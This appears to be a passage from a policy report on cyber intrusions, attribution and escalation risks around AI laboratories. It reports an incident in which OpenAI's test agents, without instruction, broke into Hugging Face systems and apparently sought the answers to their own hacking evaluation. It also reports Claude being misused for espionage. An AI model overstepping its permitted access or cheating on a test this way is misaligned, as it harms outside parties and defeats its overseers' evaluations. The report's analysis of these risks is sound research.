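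China has made similar accusations. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. By the ministry's account, the operation began in 2022 with attacks on the mobile phones of the center's staff, and the NSA later used 42 specialized tools against the center's internal network. The ministry warned that interference with the center could disrupt communications, finance and electricity.

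The United States has not confirmed any of this. But a time service holds few secrets, and much infrastructure depends on it. A Chinese analyst who believed the story and reasoned as CISA did about water companies would conclude that the Americans were preparing for sabotage.

Reports in the American press, such as those on Nitro Zeus, the contingency plan for Iran, make this less far-fetched. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning and partly to prepare for a major conflict. President Trump called the story untrue. No American attack on either country's grid is publicly known to have followed.

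If these reports are right, American officials know from their own practice that a foothold can sit unused for years, and Chinese officials probably know it from theirs. This should make both slower to assume that an attack is about to start. It should also make them more willing to believe that the other side's footholds are for more than spying.

### How a foothold in a utility could threaten a training run

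An AI data center usually gets at least some of its electricity, cooling and communications from outside companies. Someone who controlled a nearby substation could therefore interrupt a training run without entering the laboratory's network. CISA and its partners warned in 2024 that Volt Typhoon's access could let it disrupt energy and water controls or manipulate the heating and cooling of server rooms. Their warning was about server rooms in general, but overheating would be a serious problem for a training cluster.

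Public evidence does not show footholds aimed at AI data centers. Microsoft, CISA and Black Lotus Labs name the sectors that Volt Typhoon entered, but none lists AI data centers as a separate category. This is weak evidence that no such footholds exist, because victims often stay anonymous and the lists include energy, water and information technology companies, any of which might serve a data center.

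DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that, according to sources, Energy Department facilities and utilities had also been affected. QTFY scanned devices at an American semiconductor company in February 2024 but failed to get in. Later that year it used previously unknown software flaws against the three Energy Department laboratories. Some of the department's laboratories run very large supercomputers, but the agencies do not identify the three laboratories or the systems the group reached in their timeline of QTFY's activity.

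Texas, one of the three states where Silent Train was most active, is also home to OpenAI's large data center at Abilene. The Lumen researchers attribute the concentration of activity in these states to their military bases, defense contractors and communications networks, which seems a sufficient explanation. The idea that Volt Typhoon is targeting AI is an inference from what its access might allow.

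Suppose that a laboratory saves a checkpoint every hour during a 90-day training run, and that an attack on its utility cuts off its power for a day. The laboratory loses up to an hour of computation, the day itself and perhaps another 11 hours restarting thousands of chips. That adds up to 36 hours, or less than 2% of the run. Delaying the model by a month would take about 20 such outages, and the laboratory would almost certainly find another source of power before then.

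An attacker who physically damaged equipment could do much more harm, since a large power transformer may take a year or more to replace. But some data centers generate their own electricity, and backup generators could at least give the laboratory time to save its work and shut down safely.

A foothold in a utility is mainly useful for crude sabotage. The intruder can't use it to copy the model weights or corrupt the training data, and the laboratory would notice an outage immediately. An outage is also likely to hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Cutting power to homes and hospitals would be an attack on critical infrastructure, which governments have promised not to carry out in peacetime, and it might draw a harsher response than spoiling a training run.

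Footholds in utilities nevertheless make the dilemma harder to manage, because their significance can change even if the intruder does nothing. Suppose Chinese hackers broke into a power company in 2021 to prepare for a war over Taiwan. If an AI company later builds a data center that buys electricity from that company, the foothold becomes a potential threat to the data center. American investigators who discover the foothold after that might think China was preparing to stop an AI project.

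A government could make the opposite mistake and suspect sabotage when an intruder interested in AI had entered the utility only to read a data center's power consumption. After Volt Typhoon, American investigators would be inclined to see any Chinese intruder near a utility's control systems as a saboteur.

### The American response and its results

The United States responded to Volt Typhoon mostly with police work and publicity. The agencies published the group's methods and told victims how to remove the intruders, and the FBI obtained court orders to delete the group's software from hijacked routers. American diplomats raised the intrusions in Geneva. The Justice Department took similar action against other Chinese groups. It disrupted a network linked to Flax Typhoon in September 2024 and QTFY's platforms in August 2026. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure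 of two more tools, Microscan and FishHub.

As far as the public knows, neither country has escalated. China hasn't used its footholds to disrupt anything, and the United States hasn't answered with force or a destructive cyberattack. Some of the American response may be secret.

Martin thinks the United States was right not to retaliate, because China had not set off any of its booby traps and US officials saw no sign that it intended to. He wants Washington to warn Beijing of severe consequences if it ever sets one off. He finds retaliation for Salt Typhoon even harder to justify, since the United States presumably spies on China in much the same way and benefits from it.

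This is useful evidence about $e$, the share of misreadings that lead to a more severe response. Volt Typhoon was probably not misread, but the agencies were highly confident that a rival was preparing to sabotage the country's power and water, and the government still only expelled the intruders and warned about them. It would presumably respond no more harshly to a spy it mistook for a saboteur, so $e$ may be quite low in peacetime. The case is much weaker evidence about $m$, the share of harmless intrusions that victims misread, because this intrusion probably wasn't harmless.

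Still, this is one case, and the circumstances were favorable. The agencies expected an attack only in a major crisis or conflict, and none came, so officials had years to find and close the footholds. They also had no reason to think a blackout would leave the country permanently behind. A government that discovered a foothold near its most important training run, weeks before the run was due to finish, would have less time and might believe it had more to lose.

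The response also did little to stop the hacking. Another network of hijacked devices, related to the one that Volt Typhoon lost in 2023, has since more than doubled in size. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes a cycle in which American agencies find and disrupt these networks and Chinese groups rebuild them.

Volt Typhoon's replacement is also much harder to investigate. With Silent Train, the group can link a new chain of hijacked devices in under two minutes, use it against a single target, then discard it. Horka put the average session at roughly four hours. Zetter reported that the hackers often leave a victim's network within hours or even minutes and erase their tracks, though they also steal passwords that could let them return. This is close to the quick re-entry that would let a state manage with fewer standing footholds. Short visits also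 leave investigators with less evidence of the hackers' purpose. The agencies reached their 2024 conclusion largely by studying what the intruders had done over months and years inside the same networks.

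## Documented cases of intrusions blamed on the wrong party

The American interpretation of Volt Typhoon depends on the group being Chinese. The agencies probably identified it correctly, but investigators in other cases have started with the wrong suspect, sometimes because the intruder deliberately misled them.

### How investigators identify an intruder

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and on whose behalf. Investigators usually start with technical traces, such as the intruder's code and habits, because hackers reuse what works. These traces are also among the easiest evidence to fake, since anyone who has a group's code can copy parts of it.

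The servers and web addresses behind an intrusion may lead back to whoever paid for them, but intruders rent them under false names or take over someone else's. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, examined a 2018 attack and traced one server from Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria, then to a buyer using a privacy service in Norway. A related web address had contact details in Sweden and an email address that also appeared on a small network in Kazakhstan, but the trail went no further.

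Intruders' working hours can suggest their time zone, but hackers can work at night. In the same case, the attackers were busiest outside Korean office hours, which Kaspersky's researchers thought might reflect the attackers' time zone or just a wish to avoid notice. The choice of target is harder to fake, because intruders have to break into whatever they actually want. But it is weak evidence of who broke into an AI laboratory, since so many states and companies would like to see inside one.

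Secret intelligence is the hardest evidence to fake. A government may have intercepted the hackers' messages, recruited one of them or broken into their computers, and forgers can't easily plant false evidence in places they don't know the government is watching. But the government can't publish this evidence without risking the source. Governments also collect some of this evidence by hacking, as the NSA did when it broke into the computers that Chinese operators were using. One of the best protections against blaming the wrong state therefore depends partly on hacking, which is the practice that creates the cybersecurity dilemma.

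Investigators can blame the wrong hackers for an intrusion. They can also identify the right hackers but the wrong sponsor, for example by assuming that criminals were working for a government. Even if they get both right, they can misjudge the intrusion's purpose and mistake spying for sabotage.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar division for attacks by AI systems, treating whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate findings. It also cites the Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal scholars to the international law of cyber operations, which warns that tracing an operation to a government's computers is "usually insufficient evidence" for blaming that government. None of the three findings would establish the purpose of an attack, since the records of what an intruder did reveal "behavior, not intent", as the security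 company Trend Micro puts it.

### Four earlier cases

| Case | Early suspects | Responsible | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Young hackers in California and Israel | Under four weeks |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Supporters of Islamic State | Russian military intelligence | Two months in the press, ten years for a formal French accusation |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea and China, among others | Russian military intelligence | About two weeks in the press, 32 months for an indictment |
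| Turla, disclosed 2019 | Iran, for anyone who followed the tools and servers | Turla, a Russian group | About 18 months |

In February 1998, intruders broke into US military networks in an incident known as Solar Sunrise. Some officials suspected Iraq because the United States was preparing to bomb it and some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, though the intruders had not tried to implicate Iraq. Before the end of the month, the FBI found that the intruders included two teenagers in California.

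In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. France was still recovering from the terrorist attacks of that January, so the claim was easy to believe, and terrorism prosecutors opened an investigation. By June, investigators suspected APT28, a group within Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU.

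Malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on February 9, 2018. Within days, the security company Intezer saw links to Chinese groups. Others noticed similarities to the code of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky's software then found a hidden record of how the malware had been built, which exactly matched the record in Lazarus's programs and no other file the company had.

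Some of Kaspersky's researchers still doubted that Lazarus was responsible. Lazarus protected its code with passwords of 30 characters or more, while this attacker had used "123". North Korea also had little reason to ruin a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. The researchers checked the record by hand and found that it didn't match the program it was attached to. In a follow-up article on Securelist, they concluded that someone had deliberately copied it from Lazarus. Kaspersky saw some resemblance to APT28's methods but did not name a culprit.

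The forged evidence pointing to North Korea in the 2018 Winter Olympics cyberattack fooled people for a few weeks at most. By February 26, US intelligence sources were blaming Russian military spies posing as North Koreans, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018). In October 2020, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced an indictment that covered the attack. Prosecutors called the attempt to frame North Korea a failed false flag, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* reported.

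In October 2019, British and American agencies disclosed that Turla had taken over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers, who probably didn't know. Because these tools and servers were not forgeries, an investigator could have correctly traced one of the intrusions to an Iranian server and still blamed the wrong group. Turla may have been more interested in the Iranians' access than in disguising itself.

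No government retaliated against the wrong party in any of these cases. But in Solar Sunrise and at TV5Monde, suspicion fell on an enemy the victim was already fighting or about to fight. The equivalent suspect for an American AI laboratory would be China, and for a Chinese laboratory it would be the United States.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face, an American company, runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, the company disclosed that an AI agent working without human direction had broken into some of its internal systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was or whether the model behind it was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download.

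Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it while the company was testing how well they could hack. The two companies' accounts, including a later technical report by OpenAI, give this sequence.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Detects the intruder and stops it | Doesn't notice that its agents are responsible |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion, author unknown | Learns of the intrusion within a day |
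| 17 | Hears from OpenAI as a customer | Asks whether its own data are affected |
| 19 | Is still investigating | Receives an alert about odd activity in its own network, but sees no connection |
| 20 | Confirms that the two investigations match | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and calls |
| 21 | Says it believes OpenAI meant no harm | Announces that its models were responsible |

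OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' intrusion nine days after they entered the company's systems and a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the delay at roughly ten days. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI told it, according to *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, a Reuters story carried by Calcalist. OpenAI said the Reuters reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but wouldn't say what they were.

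OpenAI's models had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face, but on July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it might be a victim too. If asked that day whether it had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would presumably have said no and believed it. OpenAI saw the connection only after it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

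OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged odd activity, and staff traced it to the same hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, told the Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell. In a detailed timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company says the only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the hacking test. It concluded that the agent was trying to steal the answers. This is convincing, but Hugging Face knew about the test by then. In mid-July, the same five datasets might have suggested a criminal looking for new techniques or a government studying how well AI can hack.

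Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the timeline, noticed that the agent only asked the cloud service to simulate destructive commands. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That seems true, but a saboteur preparing for a future crisis would also want to learn which commands would work without running them yet.

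Hugging Face avoided blaming the wrong party because it did not name a culprit. According to *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, who spent decades in US national security work, had expected the first attack of this kind to come from a criminal group.

Evidence about an AI agent tends to be split between companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) explains that the victim sees what the agent does, while the company that runs the model has the logs showing who is using it, and neither can easily match its evidence to the other's. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI computer in its evidence, so it might have solved the case alone. But the same name would have appeared if hackers had taken over OpenAI's computer and attacked from there, as Turla did with the Iranians' servers.

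Even with all the evidence, the intrusion into Hugging Face is odd to attribute, because OpenAI owned and had deployed the system but nobody had ordered it to break in.

### If the victim had been a rival's laboratory

Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese and says, "This would be an international crisis." It would have been just as awkward if OpenAI's agents had looked for their answers at a Chinese laboratory and got as far as they did at Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would have found that an intruder had gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories, and they would have found the name of an OpenAI computer in the logs. OpenAI and the US government would both have sincerely denied involvement.

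The running example from earlier sections shows how much depends on whether investigators consider an accident at all. Suppose they think that 10% of such intruders are preparing sabotage, 89% are spying and 1% are runaway tests. This intruder has opened only the answers to a hacking test, which 80% of runaway tests would do but only 1% of spies and saboteurs. The chance that it is a runaway test is then

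$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.45.$$

The chance of sabotage falls from 10% to about 6%, below the 8% at which the government in the example acts. If the investigators had not considered an accident, the chance would have stayed at 10%, because spies and saboteurs are equally unlikely to want the answers.

These numbers are invented, and changing them could reverse the result. A spy might well open hacking tests to learn how well Chinese models attack American networks. If 10% of spies and saboteurs would do this, the chance of a runaway test is only about 7% and the chance of sabotage about 9%, so the government acts after all. Since July 2026, at least, investigators everywhere have known that accidents of this kind happen.

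A confession might not have helped much. OpenAI would have been telling a rival state that its secret model had broken into one of that state's laboratories on its own, to cheat on a test. The explanation would have been true but would have sounded like a cover story. To support it, OpenAI would have had to share logs from an unreleased model, which the US government might not have allowed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". A Chinese official would have had much less reason to believe that. A similar incident today would also follow a CIA official's public remarks about spying on Chinese companies.

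OpenAI might also have kept quiet. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, point out that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving their internal models, and that this one probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws. The public knows mostly what the companies chose to disclose. The United States and China have a new channel for talking about AI, but a government could use it to explain an incident only if the responsible company had noticed the problem and told that government.

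Still, a "crisis" could be mild or severe. The agents did little damage, and China might have treated the case as ordinary American spying, much as the United States responded to Volt Typhoon with expulsions and publicity. The result would probably have been a serious diplomatic dispute rather than violence, unless the intruder had been found in a training cluster at a tense moment.

### Companies that judge authorship themselves

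Governments often depend on companies to tell them about an intrusion, and companies sometimes decide on their own who was responsible. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told the staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *OpenAI was hacked, revealing internal secrets and raising national security concerns* emphasized in its headline that the public had not been told for about a year.

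The executives may have been right, but if they misidentified the sponsor, the government had no chance to correct them. Dismissing a foreign spy as a lone hacker is a less dramatic kind of mistake, and it would be hard to detect from outside the company.

In November 2025 Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to run an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. People chose the targets and supervised, while Claude did most of the work. Anthropic could judge some of this well because, unlike the victims, it could see the hackers' instructions to Claude. But its report left out the technical details that outsiders would need to check who the hackers were, and some security researchers complained. Chocron and colleagues still call the group "suspected".

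Other companies word their claims more cautiously. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Proofpoint blamed a "China-aligned" group for impersonating an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal passwords from AI policy experts. The phrase "China-aligned" leaves open whether the Chinese government gave the orders.

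Companies also have their own reasons to prefer one culprit over another. Losing secrets to a foreign intelligence service is less embarrassing than losing them to an amateur, but blaming an amateur avoids awkward questions from the government. Although these motives don't mean that OpenAI or Anthropic blamed the wrong party, they are reasons for a government to examine the evidence itself before acting on a company's judgment.

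### Who would gain from a false flag

A state that is behind in AI might gain the most from framing another country. If it ruined an American training run and the United States blamed China, it would have set back one leader and perhaps provoked an attack on the other. The disguise would only need to last until the United States responded. Russia is behind in AI, and its military intelligence service has already tried to frame North Korea.

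The United States and China have less to gain from framing a third country. Either would find it hard to do so for a sophisticated attack on the other's laboratories, because there are so few plausible suspects. A Chinese or American saboteur would probably rather make the attack look like the work of a criminal, or make the damage look like the result of a faulty batch of chips.

Others might want to blame a foreign state for less ambitious reasons. An employee selling secrets would welcome a search for foreign hackers, and so might a commercial rival that had broken in. A laboratory that had wasted months on a failed run, or lost control of a model, could blame sabotage to avoid embarrassment. (OpenAI did the opposite in July 2026, to its credit, although Hugging Face's evidence might have led to OpenAI anyway.)

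AI may be making it easier to imitate other hackers. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents posed as five known Russian, Chinese and North Korean hacking groups and attacked simulated networks defended by other AI agents. Each disguise was based on a public catalog of the group's techniques. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, and between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agents used in them were on the imitated group's list. All ten attacks on a better-protected military network failed.

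The researchers, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security tools, conclude that investigators might plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because no investigator tried to distinguish the agents from the groups, and many groups share techniques. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents also used the same tactic, which was in none of the group profiles. If real hackers all come to rely on the same few models, investigators may easily recognize the model but have trouble identifying who used it.

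A victim's secret intelligence can expose even a convincing false flag. The forged record in Olympic Destroyer was very good, but American officials saw through it in about two weeks, and AI imitation of a group's techniques would not obviously have fooled them for longer. A state with weaker intelligence services would be easier to deceive, as would a company that had to judge from its own logs.

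### Better attribution and the habit of waiting

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) goes further than the record so far supports in claiming that advanced AI will make confident attribution impossible. Investigators eventually corrected all the mistakes described here, although nobody knows how many others remain uncorrected. AI also helps investigators. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, though this showed what the intruder had done, not who had sent it.

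Chocron and colleagues think existing methods are good enough for single incidents but too slow for large numbers of them. They propose that the victim, through a body such as the police, place a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it and then ask AI companies to search their logs for that phrase. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to evade it. An operator can remove the phrase by rewriting everything before the agent reads it, so the researchers also used the content itself as a marker, such as a particular combination of topic and tone, and this still worked after rewriting. The method requires the companies to cooperate, and it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, as a foreign intelligence service could.

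Governments usually wait before assigning blame, which is the better reason for calm. The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017, and Britain and the United States publicly blamed North Korea that December, according to the references in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). The law can also delay a response. Benjamin Brake argued in Roll Call's *The Law of Cyber Self-Defense Is Far From Clear* (2015) that even a state that knew who had attacked it would have to persuade its allies that the attack was serious enough to justify force, and might then have to show that the hackers' actions legally counted as a state's.

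These long delays are partly misleading, because officials often decide who was responsible well before they accuse anyone in public. The victims also had less reason to hurry, since the damage was done and nothing worse seemed to be coming. A government that feared losing a training run due to finish in ten days would have had its answer too late in the four earlier cases, and one day before the run finished in the Hugging Face case.

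The laboratory can still do much of what is needed in those ten days without knowing who was responsible, including expelling the intruder, checking its own data and pausing the run. The government needs to know who did it mainly if it wants to threaten or punish someone, and punishment can usually wait.

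## Experiments, war games and incident data on cyber escalation

Governments did not retaliate in the known cases where investigators first suspected the wrong party, but none of those cases involved a target that officials thought could decide the balance of power. Researchers have studied escalation more systematically by asking people how they would respond to cyberattacks, running war games and cataloguing real incidents. Most have found that hacking seldom leads to the use of force. But nearly all of this work concerns attacks that do some damage, rather than intrusions in which someone only looks around, and none of the main studies is about an AI laboratory.

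### How people respond to cyberattacks in surveys

Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online labor market Mechanical Turk, to read about an attack on US infrastructure. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) lists nine versions, all about a power plant, that combine three kinds of attack (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three kinds of result (economic damage, deaths and nuclear fallout).

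Kreps and Schneider, who published their full study in 2019, wrote in Good Authority that when the attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, compared with 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. They thought people might find it hard to imagine a cyberattack on that scale, or might doubt that anyone could identify the attacker. The Washington Post reported that many respondents didn't want to retaliate by hacking either, often because they feared that the United States would suffer more, given how heavily it depends on the internet.

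Later researchers have disagreed about what most affects public support for retaliation. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, found that support depended less on the type of attack or the damage than on how certain the government was about the attacker and when it found out. Jardine, Porter and Shandler, in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, surveyed 2,025 Americans and also found less support when attribution was less certain, though this depended on whom people suspected. Leal and Musgrave, whose work is summarized in Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, found that the damage mattered a lot, and more than whether the victim was a business, a hospital or the military. Their respondents thought billions of dollars in losses called for about the same retaliation as several deaths. If the same holds for AI laboratories, public support for retaliation might depend more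 on the financial loss from a ruined training run than on the fact that the target was an AI laboratory.

A more recent study, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), seems to contradict Kreps and Schneider. The researchers gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a story about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attack was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, carried out by the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Each cadet chose one response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state. After a cyberattack, 40.7% chose to escalate, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack.

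Much of this gap comes from how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation. They counted any physical response to a cyberattack as escalation, and any response against a state for an attack by its proxy. A cadet who wanted to shoot at insurgents was escalating if the insurgents had carried out a cyberattack, but responding in kind if they had used guns. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that cadets choosing at random would also have escalated more often after cyberattacks. For attacks by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, the actual gap was larger than random choices would have produced. After a cyberattack, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with 43% if they had chosen at random. After an armed attack, 9% escalated, compared with 29% if they had chosen at random.

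The two studies' results are closer on how severe the response should be. Cadets who read about a cyberattack were about 8 percentage points less likely to choose the harshest option, a physical attack on a state. Still, about a third of them wanted some kind of physical response. Some researchers believe that responses rarely cross a "firebreak" between cyber and physical conflict, but these cadets were fairly willing to cross it.

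If only 42% of Americans would support airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed thousands, presumably far fewer would support them because an intruder had read some files. The surveys therefore suggest that the public is unlikely to push a government into retaliating. They are less informative about the government itself, which might act because it feared a future loss.

### Crisis games with a cyber option

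Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano tested whether people escalate less when they can respond by hacking. Their study, *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019), surveyed 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional countries, nuclear-armed rivals with a territorial dispute and a history of recent crises. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose cyber responses. They concluded that even people with aggressive attitudes tended not to choose military force if they could harm the rival by hacking instead.

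Jensen and Valeriano also describe earlier games with similar results. In a 2016 study by Jensen and David Banks, players were reluctant to use their most powerful cyber weapons even in military disputes. Schneider found that officials in war games played between 2011 and 2016 used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, because they worried about nuclear escalation. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) likewise reports that cyber operations may moderate crises, based on war games and survey experiments.

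Real governments have made similar choices. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and attacks that flooded websites with traffic, but not with military force.

This is good evidence that leaders can use hacking to avoid something worse. But the victim then has to judge what the intruder intends. If governments choose hacking over bombing in a crisis, intrusions will increase when victims are most nervous. Victims will probably also find a larger share of them, because states step up their network defenses in a crisis, as *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* points out. In the first section's example, a crisis raised the rate of escalation from once a decade to once every two and a half years. If the crisis also doubled the share of intruders that victims found, the rate would be 0.8 a year, or about a 7% chance of escalation in a month-long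 crisis.

Schneider also found no evidence in war games that cyber operations work well as signals, partly because the other side has trouble connecting the effect with the action that caused it. This is a problem for the use of limited sabotage as a warning under MAIM.

A later essay, the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, advises policymakers not to count on hacking to calm a crisis. One reason is that nobody has seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. Buchanan and Cunningham add that such a crisis is hard to reproduce in surveys and games, especially when most of the participants are American.

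### How players used access to nuclear command systems

The closest thing to an experiment on a decisive target is a war game about nuclear command systems, which leaders use to receive warnings and order launches. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran it with 580 players in 115 teams (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country facing an equally strong rival. In the first scenario, the rival incited an uprising in a disputed region and declared that it now ruled the region. In the second, the rival invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

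The researchers told some teams that they had a cyber exploit, a way into the rival's command system that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for a while. They told some teams that the rival had the same kind of access to their own system. This made four groups of teams, which had the exploit, the vulnerability, both or neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
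|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the rival's system only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Access and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Fear did not lead the teams that learned of a vulnerability in their own system to strike first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and in the second, the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Among their players, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more cautious about nuclear weapons.

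Teams that had access to the rival's system through an exploit were bolder. They often combined the exploit with plans to destroy the rival's nuclear forces by air strikes or special operations. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that described a campaign against those forces included the exploit. Players trusted the exploit more than they should have, since the briefing described it and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit in the second scenario still included one in their plans.

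Some of these percentages represent very few teams. If the four groups were about the same size, the 21% that used nuclear weapons would be about six teams. The teams also had no live opponent. The researchers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful so that, if players ignored it, the researchers could be confident that a weaker one wouldn't have mattered either.

These results suggest that the victim's fear might be less of a danger than the cybersecurity dilemma implies. But they also raise the concern that a state that placed footholds in a rival's AI laboratories as a deterrent might become overconfident and use them, or combine them with a physical attack.

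### Whether AI laboratories resemble nuclear command systems

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Lindsay observes that rivals have reasons to break into nuclear command systems both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable nuclear forces in war. AI laboratories also attract spies and saboteurs, so a government that found an intruder in a training cluster would have the same difficulty judging the intruder's purpose as one that found an intruder in a nuclear command system.

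The main difference is that a government whose training run is at risk could still use its armed forces, hackers and nuclear weapons. Players with a vulnerability often held back because they doubted that their nuclear weapons would work, and such a government would not have that reason for restraint. Players were also strongly averse to using nuclear weapons first, and no comparable taboo exists against hacking a rival's laboratory in return. A government that discovered a foothold in its laboratory would therefore probably show less restraint than the players did, at least if the available responses were short of nuclear war.

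But losing a training run is less urgent than losing nuclear command, because the laboratory can go back to a checkpoint and the country is no easier to attack in the meantime. A government would see the two dangers as similar only if it believed that a delay of a few months could leave it permanently behind.

Schneider and colleagues also found that some vulnerable teams let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or automated the launch, so that a cyberattack couldn't stop retaliation. This reduced the pressure to strike first but made accidents more likely. A laboratory that feared sabotage might similarly copy its weights to more places, or cut short its safety tests to finish sooner. Either would make the project harder to stop, but extra copies would make theft easier, and rushed tests could miss a dangerous flaw.

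*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralized command systems tempt states to escalate deliberately, while complex and entangled ones make accidental escalation more likely. A frontier training run concentrated in a single cluster would be a tempting target. Spreading it over several sites might reduce the temptation, but if those sites shared networks with hospitals or military users, an attack on the run could do unintended damage.

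Even the nuclear comparison rests on little evidence. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review interview, Schneider said that researchers have a lot of data about cyber operations alone but very little about cyber and nuclear weapons together. Schneider also criticized comparisons with Pearl Harbor and 9/11 for directing attention to worst cases or unlikely events. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with AI by assuming that a laboratory is like a missile force because both seem very important.

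### War games about AI

Games about rival AI projects offer a more direct comparison, but the evidence from them is much less systematic. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis described, teams sabotaged each other's AI projects, which suggests that players are willing to attack such projects and that these attacks needn't lead to a wider war. His account doesn't show how often players would mistake a spy for a saboteur, because the teams in it had really chosen sabotage.

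Many exercises of this kind are one-off events designed for discussion, and a single exercise mostly shows what its players thought of. Organizers can learn how a particular fact affects play by repeating a game and changing only that fact. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental games on AI and nuclear decisions, in which researchers could observe how people and AI systems work together under pressure.

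### What the incident data show

Experiments can't put real countries at risk, so the best check on their results is what governments have done. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute Dataset, compiled by Valeriano, Jensen and others, covers hacking between rival states. Version 2.0 lists 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. About 61% were espionage, 28% were simple disruptions, and 10.7% were attempts to degrade a system more seriously. On a severity scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means mass deaths, no incident scored above 6.

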